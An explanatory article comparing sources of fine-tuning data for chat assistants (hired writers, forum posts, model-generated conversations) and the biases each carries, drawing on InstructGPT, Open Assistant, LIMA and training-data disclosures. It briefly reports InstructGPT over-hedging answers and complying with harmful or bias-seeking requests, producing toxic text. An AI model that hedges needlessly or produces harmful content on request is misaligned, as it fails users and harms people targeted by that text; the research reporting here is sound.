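# Forum posts and machine-generated conversations as training data for chat assistants, and the biases they carry

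## How chat assistants learn from example answers

A chat assistant is a language model that developers have trained to answer requests. They train it on prompt-response pairs, each consisting of a user's request and the answer the model should give. Developers can pay people to write the answers, take them from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, Quora and Reddit, or have another language model generate them. These sources differ greatly in price, and they also differ in what the answers contain, including any assumptions about women or foreigners that a writer unintentionally reveals.

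### From predicting text to answering

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) so that it predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but doesn't reliably answer questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training models with human feedback, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a mismatch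 between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. It is further training of a pretrained model to reproduce the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs. The developer joins each pair into one sequence, with special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. The objective is still next-token prediction, except that only the response counts. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, writes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

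$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^{t} \mid x, y^{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The response's $t$-th token is $y^{t}$, and $y^{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The model has parameters $\theta$, and $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. A token adds a lot to the sum if the model gave it a very low probability, and nothing if the model predicted it with certainty, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

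Suppose the response is the token "Paris" followed by a marker that ends the answer, and the model gives these two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln(0.5) − ln(0.8), or about 0.92. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. Developers repeat this adjustment over thousands or millions of pairs.

The formula treats the prompt only as given. Developers mask the prompt's tokens, so the model processes them but is not penalized for failing to predict them. In a conversation with several exchanges, developers calculate the penalty on either every assistant message or only the last one. The model learns to produce the responses, but the prompts determine which subjects and kinds of request the training covers.

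The formula doesn't measure whether a response is true, courteous or fair. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an example answer, whether it is a correct line of code or a joke at someone's expense. Jiang notes that supervised fine-tuning shows the model only answers to copy and gives it no explicit feedback on undesirable ones. Later stages can supply that feedback, often through a preference model, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers how to score any answer. During supervised fine-tuning, much of the developer's control comes from choosing whose answers to use.

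### Who writes the prompt and who writes the response

A human demonstration is a response that a person writes to train an assistant, usually under written guidelines. Jiang describes the Dolly dataset, for which employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses under rules that barred them from consulting online material or the output of generative AI. Forum data are questions, answers and votes from community sites, where people write for one another. Huge quantities already exist, but mining them risks taking in harmful content.

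Pseudo-data, also called synthetic data, are prompts, responses or whole conversations that a language model generates. The model that generates them is the teacher model, and the model trained on them is the student model.

A pair can mix human and machine text. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an open chat model trained on conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides, starting from seed questions taken from Quora and Stack Overflow. Vicuna, another open model from 2023, was trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online, so people wrote only the prompts. Instruction backtranslation instead takes an existing piece of web text as the response and has a model infer what request the text might answer.

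| Source of the prompt | Source of the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers or users of a product | Hired writers | The demonstrations of Ouyang and colleagues |
| Forum user | Forum user | A Stack Overflow question with its top answer |
| Model, starting from a forum question | Model | The conversations of Xu and colleagues |
| Chatbot user | Model | Shared ChatGPT conversations, as in Vicuna |
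| Model | Author of a web page | Instruction backtranslation |
| Model, starting from a few human examples | Model | Self-Instruct, a method for multiplying a small set of tasks |

The table matters for arguments about bias because "data from Quora" can mean two different things. The student model may learn to reproduce what Quora's users wrote, or it may learn to reproduce what ChatGPT wrote about subjects those users raised. In the second case, the users' own answers never enter the training set.

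### One question, three answers

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Someone posts on a forum that Fernpad, a note-taking program, has closed immediately after opening ever since the 4.2 update, and that reinstalling it did not help. The answer with the most votes reads:

> Same here, this drove me nuts for two days. Dave's post above is half right, but you DON'T need to wipe the whole folder. Just deleting index.db is enough, and it rebuilds itself. That worked for me on 4.2.1. This is the third time the devs have broken this, do they even test? EDIT: the portable version is different, the pinned thread covers it.

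A language model that receives only the question might write:

> I'm sorry to hear that you're having trouble with Fernpad. There are several things you can try. First, restart your computer and check that your operating system is up to date. If that doesn't work, try running the program as an administrator or clearing its cache. You can also uninstall and reinstall the program. If the problem persists, contact Fernpad's support team.

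A hired writer who has guidelines to follow and time to look the problem up might produce:

> After the 4.2 update, a damaged search index often causes this crash. To fix it, you can close Fernpad, copy its data folder to keep your notes safe, then rename index.db to index.old and start the program again. It will build a new index, which may take a few minutes. These steps are for the installed version. The portable version keeps its files in a different place, so let me know if you use that one.

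The forum answer contains a fix its author has tried, but it makes an awkward training target. An assistant that repeats "worked for me" reports an experience it never had. "Dave" and the pinned thread refer to things a chat user cannot see. The author's irritation with the developers is normal among people with the same problem but odd from an assistant. The author also tells a stranger to delete a file without suggesting a backup.

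The model-written answer is polite and self-contained, but it is generic and recommends reinstalling, which the user has already tried. Real pseudo-data can have similar flaws. In a sample conversation from Xu and colleagues about a faulty Google Play account, ChatGPT suggests reinstalling the app in its first answer and again in its last.

The demonstration keeps the forum's fix, adds the backup and leaves out the poster's personal story. Writing it took someone perhaps twenty minutes. A hired writer who had never heard of Fernpad and skipped the research would have produced something close to the model's list, while a strong model with access to the thread could have written the good version. The example shows typical tendencies, but how often each one occurs has to be measured.

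### From Reddit threads to hired writers

Forum data came first, because conversational models needed far more text than anyone would pay for. In 2019 a Microsoft team, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, dating from 2005 to 2017. A Reddit discussion forms a tree, in which each post can have several replies. The team took every path from the opening post to a final reply as one conversation. For a conversation history $S$ of $m$ tokens and a reply $T$ that runs to token $N$, the model estimated

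$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th token of the whole conversation. The negative logarithm of this product is the fine-tuning loss given earlier. The practical difference lies in whose words count as the response. A Reddit thread has no user and no assistant, so each message after the first served as a target in its turn, and the model learned to imitate everyone.

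The team filtered out exchanges with web links, replies with words from a large blocklist, very bland replies, and whole subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were likely to contain offensive content. Crowd workers then compared the medium-sized model's replies with real Reddit replies for relevance, preferring the model's in 45% of judgments and the human ones in 47%. A variant that re-ranked its candidate replies to avoid blandness did slightly better than the humans. Zhang and colleagues suspected that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet memes that the judges did not know, which would make them poor examples for a chat assistant to learn from. The team also warned that the model's output might reflect "gender and other historical biases implicit in the data" and that the model might agree with unethical statements. Because the model occasionally produced toxic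 replies, the team did not release the code for generating them.

Google's Meena followed in January 2020. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, extracted 867 million pairs from public social media conversations on platforms they did not name. Each pair was a message and up to seven messages before it. A commercial classifier screened out potentially unsafe or offensive text, and a separate rule discarded messages from any author with "bot" in the username. Human judges decided whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 48% for DialoGPT.

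Neither measure covered whether a reply was useful to someone with a problem, and factual accuracy counted only as one part of making sense. When the researchers sampled the model's replies to a question about why it liked the ocean, one described a move to Hawaii and a degree course in marine biology. That reply succeeds as an imitation of a person on social media, but an assistant needs a different target.

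In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions rather than imitate forum conversations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test for sensitivity to different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors had detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions. They wrote the first prompts themselves because customers of the base model, GPT-3, rarely submitted plain instructions. Later prompts came mostly from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 training prompts, while DialoGPT had used roughly 11,000 times as many exchanges.

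Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, after the smaller model was trained on both demonstrations and the contractors' rankings of model outputs. They also preferred models fine-tuned on demonstrations alone to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Training on both, however, did not significantly improve on GPT-3's results in two standard tests of social bias.

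### The open projects of 2023

ChatGPT's success made many groups want an assistant of their own, but few could hire a team of writers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) wrote in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that good human feedback data were expensive to create and often remained proprietary. Their project, Open Assistant, tried to use volunteers instead of paid writers. Its published plan copied the three steps of InstructGPT. Volunteers would write more than 50,000 prompt-response pairs, encouraged by a leaderboard and small gifts. They would then rank several model answers to each prompt, and the rankings would guide a final round of training.

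Besides collecting volunteers' writing, the project's organiser, LAION, a group known for its open AI datasets, asked contributors to scrape websites, gather public datasets and perform data augmentation (turning existing text into new training examples, often with a language model's help). Contributors worked on Stack Exchange archives, Yahoo and Zhihu questions, and arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. On its *Datasets* page, LAION set a common format consisting of an instruction, a response, the name of the source and optional notes. Submissions needed a permissive licence and could not contain child sexual abuse material or private personal information, but the listed requirements did not cover accuracy, tone or bias.

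The organisers combined sources because they thought each kind had a weakness. In LAION's *Supervised Datasets*, they argued that collections of language tasks could teach a model many abilities but did not look like normal conversation, while dialogue datasets encouraged natural replies but put less weight on correctness. They still considered human feedback "the main ingredient".

In March 2023, an overlapping group of volunteers released *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 43 million instructions that they described as almost purely synthetic. About three quarters came from reformatted academic datasets, which often had short answers and artificial tasks. The group hypothesized that a model could become a capable chatbot without a human feedback stage if it trained first on this average-quality material and then on a small, high-quality set. They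 published models along with the data, but no comparison that would settle whether the hypothesis was right.

Practice has since shifted heavily towards synthetic data. According to the RLHF Book, as few as 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. However, a model's performance on tasks is weak evidence of its bias, meaning a systematic tilt in what it says about particular groups or viewpoints, or in how well it serves them. A student model could get better at mathematics and programming while also picking up its teacher's political leanings, and a model trained on forum posts could learn working fixes along with the posters' prejudices. The question is whether these cheaper sources can replace human demonstrations, and how much bias they would add.

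## The case for answers written by people for the purpose

The main argument for human demonstrations is that they give a developer control over how an assistant behaves. The developer can write guidelines on when the assistant should refuse, how it should express doubt and what tone it should take, then pay people to write answers that follow them and train the model on those answers. If the assistant then behaves badly, the developer can look for the instruction responsible and change it.

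Forum users never saw such guidelines, and forums lack some of the examples an assistant needs most. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a post, or thinks answering would be dangerous, can scroll past, which leaves no text to learn from. An assistant has to reply to everyone, so it needs examples of declining a request, admitting ignorance and asking what the user meant. A teacher model produces such replies, but in the manner its developer chose, so a student model trained on them learns another company's policy. Human writers can also supply knowledge that forums and existing models may lack, such as how an experienced auditor works through a client's accounts.

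### The InstructGPT demonstrations

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern that later projects copied. Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and used four criteria to choose among the candidates. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers checked how often these judgments matched their own, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The team asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

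Contractors wrote all but 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts. There were fewer separate pieces of writing than prompts, because the team turned some instructions into several training examples by varying the sample cases. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. Including the validation examples, the demonstrations total only about 620,000 tokens, which is fewer words than *War and Peace*.

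This small set beat much larger collections made for other purposes. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of standard language tasks with instructions added. In comparisons with the model trained on the demonstrations, evaluators preferred the FLAN model's answers only 30% of the time and the T0 model's 27%. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that these compilations favor tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The result supports writing answers for the intended use, but the comparison included neither forum posts nor conversations from a strong teacher model. The evaluators were also largely the same contractors who had written the demonstrations.

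The guidelines seem to have shaped the model's faults as well as its strengths. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. The finished model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It also hedged too much. Its answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected they had caused this by telling contractors to reward "epistemic humility" when ranking answers.

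These faults partly support the case for control, because the researchers could name an instruction that probably caused them. However, InstructGPT learned from rankings as well as demonstrations, so its behavior doesn't show how much the demonstrations alone contributed.

### OpenAssistant Conversations

The volunteers of Open Assistant tested whether a project could get similar material without paying for it. Kilcher and colleagues released 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. The messages form trees, as on Reddit, but each one belongs to either a user or an assistant, and volunteers played both parts. The project divided the work into five steps, so that nobody had to complete a whole conversation:

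1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This task was so popular that a lottery decided which prompts went forward.
2. Other volunteers checked the prompt for spam and unsuitable content and rated its quality.
3. Volunteers added replies as the user or the assistant. Assistant replies earned more points because they often required research.
4. Others labeled the replies for problems such as hate speech or personal information, and rated them on scales for qualities such as politeness and humor.
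5. Volunteers ranked the competing assistant replies to the same message.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. It settles the most lopsided comparisons first and skips any later one that would contradict the earlier ones. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, because all three prefer both A and B to C, and two prefer A to B.

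Only 92,365 of the 161,443 messages were in the 10,968 complete trees. Of the 66,497 trees in total, 52,159 consisted of a single opening prompt still waiting in the lottery. The full dataset also included 8,576 messages that the project classed as synthetic.

The guidelines covered many of the situations in which forum posts make poor examples. Volunteers playing the assistant had to check facts against credible sources and warn users about the risks of medical, legal or chemical advice. When a user asked for the assistant's opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant. Rankers had to place a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Kilcher and colleagues reported that models trained on the conversations followed these guidelines closely, but gave no figure. The guidelines also called for concise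 replies, but a progress bar under the website's text box encouraged volunteers to write longer ones.

Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 contributors and reported that 89.1% identified as male and that the median age was 26. They had announced the survey in the project's Discord chat group, so it probably overrepresents the most active members. English and Spanish dominated the dataset, with Spanish so common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicized the project. A few very active people contributed a large share of the messages. The researchers concluded that the dataset was "bound to reflect the values, perspectives, and interests of the annotators." They suggested giving volunteers random Wikipedia pages as topics, which might widen the range of subjects but would not change who was writing.

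The researchers also gave one of their models political questionnaires. They found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but called the results very preliminary. Even if the finding held up, it would cover only political leaning. A group of mostly young men could be politically mixed and still know little about, for example, menopause or caring for an elderly parent.

The team fine-tuned Falcon-40B, an open base model, on only the top-ranked conversation threads. The resulting model scored 1192 in a chat comparison judged by language models, above ChatGPT's 1110, but only 0.09 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where ChatGPT scored 0.72. The team also trained a second version that added other instruction datasets, including answers from ChatGPT. It scored slightly higher than the first on HumanEval, at 0.13, and higher on a broad set of tests from OpenAI, at 0.44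 compared with 0.26, but its chat score was lower, at 1053. The volunteers' conversations seem to have been good training material for chat and insufficient for much else, although ratings by language models are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

### What developers commission now

Developers still pay people to write training data, but the writers are increasingly specialists. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that the company worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real-world knowledge work. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets that the company commissioned and datasets that it generated by distillation (training on another model's output).

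Anthropic has disclosed more about people judging answers than about people writing them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a technical report released with the model in 2026, it described crowd workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic text and preference data but does not mention commissioned demonstrations. That doesn't prove there were none, and the private datasets that Anthropic obtained from third parties, which it described only as covering "diverse domains and content types", could include answers that people wrote for the purpose.

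None of these documents gives the proportions of human and synthetic data, and the disclosure laws don't clearly require them. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 categories of information, including whether the developer used synthetic data, but none covers how much of it there was or what the human-written data cost. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists both material from "human trainers and researchers" and synthetic data, with no further detail on either. Developers regard the makeup of their data as a trade secret, and Goodwin reported that the AI company xAI sued California's attorney general over the law, partly on the ground that it forces companies to reveal such secrets.

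The European Union goes further in its template by asking which models generated the synthetic data. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and said it also used specialized internal and third-party models. Anthropic named only types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded these public summaries for transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. The lab gave a summary from the developer Pleias two A+ grades, so a much more informative disclosure is possible.

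Even a published ratio would be easy to misread. GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, most of which would normally go into pretraining. Demonstrations could be a tiny fraction of that total and still supply many of the examples from which the assistant learns how to behave.

### Cost, quality and choice of writers

Cost is the most obvious objection. If an expert charged $60 an hour and took 20 minutes per answer, both invented figures, ten thousand answers would cost $200,000 and a million would cost $20 million, before anyone checked them. Demand for such work is clearly large. LawSnap (2026) described Mercor, a broker of training data that supplies OpenAI, as a $10 billion business.

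Supporters of demonstrations reply that a developer needs relatively few of them. InstructGPT used fewer than 13,000, and LIMA, a 2023 model, used 1,000 examples, some of which its developers wrote by hand. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues argued that the whole process cost little compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took about 0.13% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The argument is strong for manners and policies, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples. It is weaker for advanced mathematics or programming, where developers have found large synthetic datasets more effective and each human answer takes far longer to write.

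Another objection is that a few writers set the standard for everyone. Only 19 of the InstructGPT contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. Three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI's screening test had also selected people who agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model toward their own preferences and those of the contractors and OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward people in its networks.

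InstructGPT's developers tested whether the model merely suited the people who trained it. A separate group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. Preference models also correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. The original group's tastes were evidently not very unusual, but the new group came from the same two hiring companies, so the test can't show how well the model suits people from very different backgrounds.

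Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Open Assistant's 13,500 volunteers show. But a developer that commissions answers can survey its writers, look for missing groups and recruit differently, whereas one that uses forum posts has to accept whoever happened to post. Ouyang and colleagues proposed giving more weight to the preferences of minority groups on text that particularly affects them. These options are an advantage of commissioned data only if developers use them, and legal limits on hiring by demographic group make that harder.

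Quality varies even when the instructions are detailed. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Among the Open Assistant volunteers who answered the survey, 59% agreed that the messages they had rated were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. Reviewing and ranking can remove much of the poor work. Kilcher and colleagues used an automatic toxicity classifier to compare the messages that moderators had deleted with those they had kept. The average score for attacks on a person's identity was 0.65% for deleted messages and 0.12% for kept ones. Both averages are low because moderators also deleted messages for other reasons, such as factual errors. But reviewing cannot produce a better answer than the best one someone wrote. By 2021, judges already preferred answers from OpenAI's WebGPT to those of its own human demonstrators.

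The developer can also have less control than supporters suggest. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document from Surge AI, a data-labeling company that worked for Anthropic, listing websites that workers should trust or avoid. Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge AI had reportedly drawn up independently. A vendor's choice of sources could bias the answers without any decision by the developer.

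A developer can also give its written guidelines to a teacher model. OpenAI already uses models to generate examples for instruction following and safety, two areas where the need for control would seem to favor human writers. People still have an advantage when the guidelines are new or ambiguous, because they can ask what a rule means, as InstructGPT's contractors did in their chat room. They may also notice cases that a rule doesn't cover. When a rule is clear and a capable model can apply it, control is a much weaker reason to pay a person.

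### Writers who use language models themselves

People who are paid to write answers may have a language model write them instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They recorded workers' keystrokes and used a classifier to detect machine-written text, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

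A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used language models to write summaries when they received no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. Summaries written with models were good but resembled one another. Workers asked not to use models wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A developer who enforces a ban on models may therefore get more varied but less complete answers.

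Both studies concern summarization, which language models do well, and Veselovsky and colleagues cautioned that their estimate might not apply to other tasks. The studies therefore don't show that a third of all expert-written data is secretly machine-generated. But models have improved greatly since 2023, so paid writers now have more reason to use them, and for a much wider range of work.

If writers use a model without disclosing it, the case for demonstrations is weaker, because the developer pays for human writing but receives answers generated by a teacher model it didn't choose, possibly with that model's political leanings and habits of refusal. An expert who openly drafts an answer with a model and then corrects it is much less of a problem, because the developer knows how the answer was produced and a person has checked it.

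Open Assistant banned contributors who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and it searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model." Kilcher and colleagues admitted that these measures could not catch everything, and a contributor could evade the phrase search by deleting one sentence. A small, closely supervised team is easier to monitor than thousands of volunteers. InstructGPT's contractors also worked before ChatGPT's release, so their demonstrations probably contain less machine-written text than most of what a developer could commission today.

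## The case for selected forum answers

Forum answers posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people, which is a clear advantage over anything a developer could commission today. The larger attraction is that they already exist. Strangers have been answering one another's questions online for decades, and their replies include good explanations of many things that people now ask an assistant. On this view, the developer's job is to select the good answers.

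Forum questions come from people who wanted to know something, whereas a contractor often has to imagine a request. People usually choose to answer questions because they know the subject, so a developer gets answers about statistics from statisticians and about bread from bakers without having to hire them. Readers then vote, comment and point out mistakes, which gives the developer a rough measure of quality for free.

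Most posts still make poor training examples, and forums contain very few polite refusals. Supporters of selection reply that an assistant needs only a small number of examples, so a developer can reject nearly all posts and write the missing kinds of answer by hand.

### The thousand examples behind LIMA

The main evidence for this position is LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without a preference model or reinforcement learning. They expected so few examples to be enough because they believed fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant. Three quarters of the pairs came from community websites.

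| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens | Share of all response text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | 10% |

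The shares in the last column come from multiplying the number of examples by their average length. By this estimate, more than half of the text LIMA learned to reproduce came from wikiHow, a site of collaboratively edited how-to articles, not a forum. WikiHow's true share was somewhat lower because the team cut off texts longer than 2,048 tokens. Stack Exchange and Reddit together supplied 550 examples and a little over a third of the text. LIMA is therefore good evidence about carefully chosen web writing, but weaker evidence about forum posts.

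### Turning posts into training examples

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, of which the programming site Stack Overflow is the most popular. Zhou and colleagues thought its answers were close enough to an assistant's that a program could pick them out. The procedure had six steps:

1. They divided the network's 179 sites into 75 on science, mathematics and technology and 99 on other subjects, such as cooking and travel, and dropped five niche sites.
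2. They drew 200 questions from each group, using a method that gave small sites a better chance.
3. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone.
4. They kept the top answer to each question if it had a score of at least 10.
5. They discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers or to Stack Exchange itself.
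6. They removed links, images and most formatting, keeping code blocks and lists. The prompt was the question's title in some examples and its longer description in others.

The method in the second step is temperature sampling. In its usual form, the probability of drawing from site $i$, which has $n_i$ questions, is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the sites in the group. If $\tau$ is 1, a site with a million questions supplies 1,000 times as many examples as a site with a thousand. The team set $\tau$ to 3, which reduces the ratio to 10, the cube root of 1,000. Without some correction of this kind, programming would have crowded out most other technical subjects.

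The rules in the fifth step deal with several of the faults in the invented Fernpad answer, whose author mentioned Dave's post and said that the fix "worked for me", but only by discarding the whole answer, including the correct fix. At about 350 characters, the answer would fail on length alone. Losing it matters little when there are millions of others to choose from, but the rules tilt the selection toward long explanations and away from quick fixes and first-hand experience, such as a cyclist's report that one brand of tire lasts twice as long as another. The rules also don't check whether an answer is true, whether it is out of date, or what it implies about women or foreigners. The team relied on Stack Exchange's voters and moderators for that.

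The wikiHow articles needed less work. For each example, the researchers picked one of the site's 19 categories at random and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the body as the response, changing the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer".

Zhou and colleagues found it harder to select good answers from Reddit, where users often vote for whatever entertains them and a sarcastic joke can beat a serious reply. They therefore chose from popular posts by hand instead of automatically taking the top answers, and used only two subreddits. In r/WritingPrompts, users suggest the premise of a story and others write it, so an entertaining reply is also a good one. They found 150 suitable pairs there, including love poems and short science fiction. They also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for general questions, but used them only to test the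 finished model. They left out the answers, which they considered unreliable.

The researchers wrote the remaining answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. For their 13 toxic or malicious prompts, they wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation. They also lightly edited some of the 50 language tasks to match the answers they had written. So even in the best-known case for forum data, people wrote a fifth of the examples for the purpose, including all those meant to teach the model to refuse.

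### LIMA against the assistants of 2023

To test LIMA, Zhou and colleagues collected answers from five other models in April 2023. The 300 prompts were the 70 from r/AskReddit and 230 that a second group of the researchers had written. Crowd workers saw two answers to a prompt and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. In the paper's best-known result, the workers judged LIMA's answers equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

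A critical post titled *MetaAI* objected that this figure lumps wins together with ties, and listed them separately:

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-4 won about three times as often as it lost against LIMA. Assuming that the strength of judges' preferences follows a bell curve, the post estimated that judges who had to choose would have picked LIMA's answer 29% of the time. This is a fair correction to the headline. LIMA's record was still impressive for a model with 1,000 training examples, since its commercial rivals may have learned from millions of real users' prompts.

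LIMA's comparison with Alpaca is more useful than its comparison with GPT-4, because LIMA and Alpaca differed mainly in their fine-tuning data. Both started from the same LLaMA model, and Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples generated by a language model. LIMA won twice as often as it lost. The result favors a small, careful selection over a large set of early machine-generated data, but the teacher models of 2026 are far stronger than the one that generated Alpaca's examples.

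*MetaAI* also criticized the researchers for running no standard benchmarks, such as the general knowledge test MMLU or TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Readers who replied defended the human evaluation. One pointed out that MMLU measures capabilities that this kind of training hardly changes, and another that benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data. Both points have some merit, but a crowd worker can easily prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake. An assistant trained on old forum posts might make such mistakes, so a test of factual accuracy would have been worth running.

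The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent, and six failed to do what the prompt asked. Because 43 of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format, the team added 13 less familiar prompts to the other seven. Of the 20 answers to these prompts, nine were excellent and four failed. The samples are small, and the test was not fully independent, because the people who wrote the training prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts beforehand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that this left shared assumptions in the data.

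### What the selection contributed

LIMA's overall results can't show how much the filtering helped, because the large pretrained model may account for most of the performance. LIMA therefore reports separate experiments that trained a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different sets of 2,000 examples, since 1,000 gave less stable results at this size. Each trained version answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

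A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on unfiltered answers from the same sites. This is the most direct evidence that selection matters, but the filters selected for style as well as quality, removing short or personal answers along with low-scoring ones. A grader that preferred long, impersonal answers could have produced a similar gap even if the filtered answers were no more accurate.

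The filtered Stack Exchange answers also gave significantly better results than wikiHow articles. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to variety, because every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question, while people ask many kinds of questions on Stack Exchange, but they acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Given this result, it is somewhat surprising that wikiHow supplied half of LIMA's training text.

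In the last of these experiments, the team repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times the starting amount. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the resulting answers hardly changed. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was a fairly weak judge of, say, a subtle point in statistics, and it graded only helpfulness, so a model could have learned more facts from the extra examples without scoring higher.

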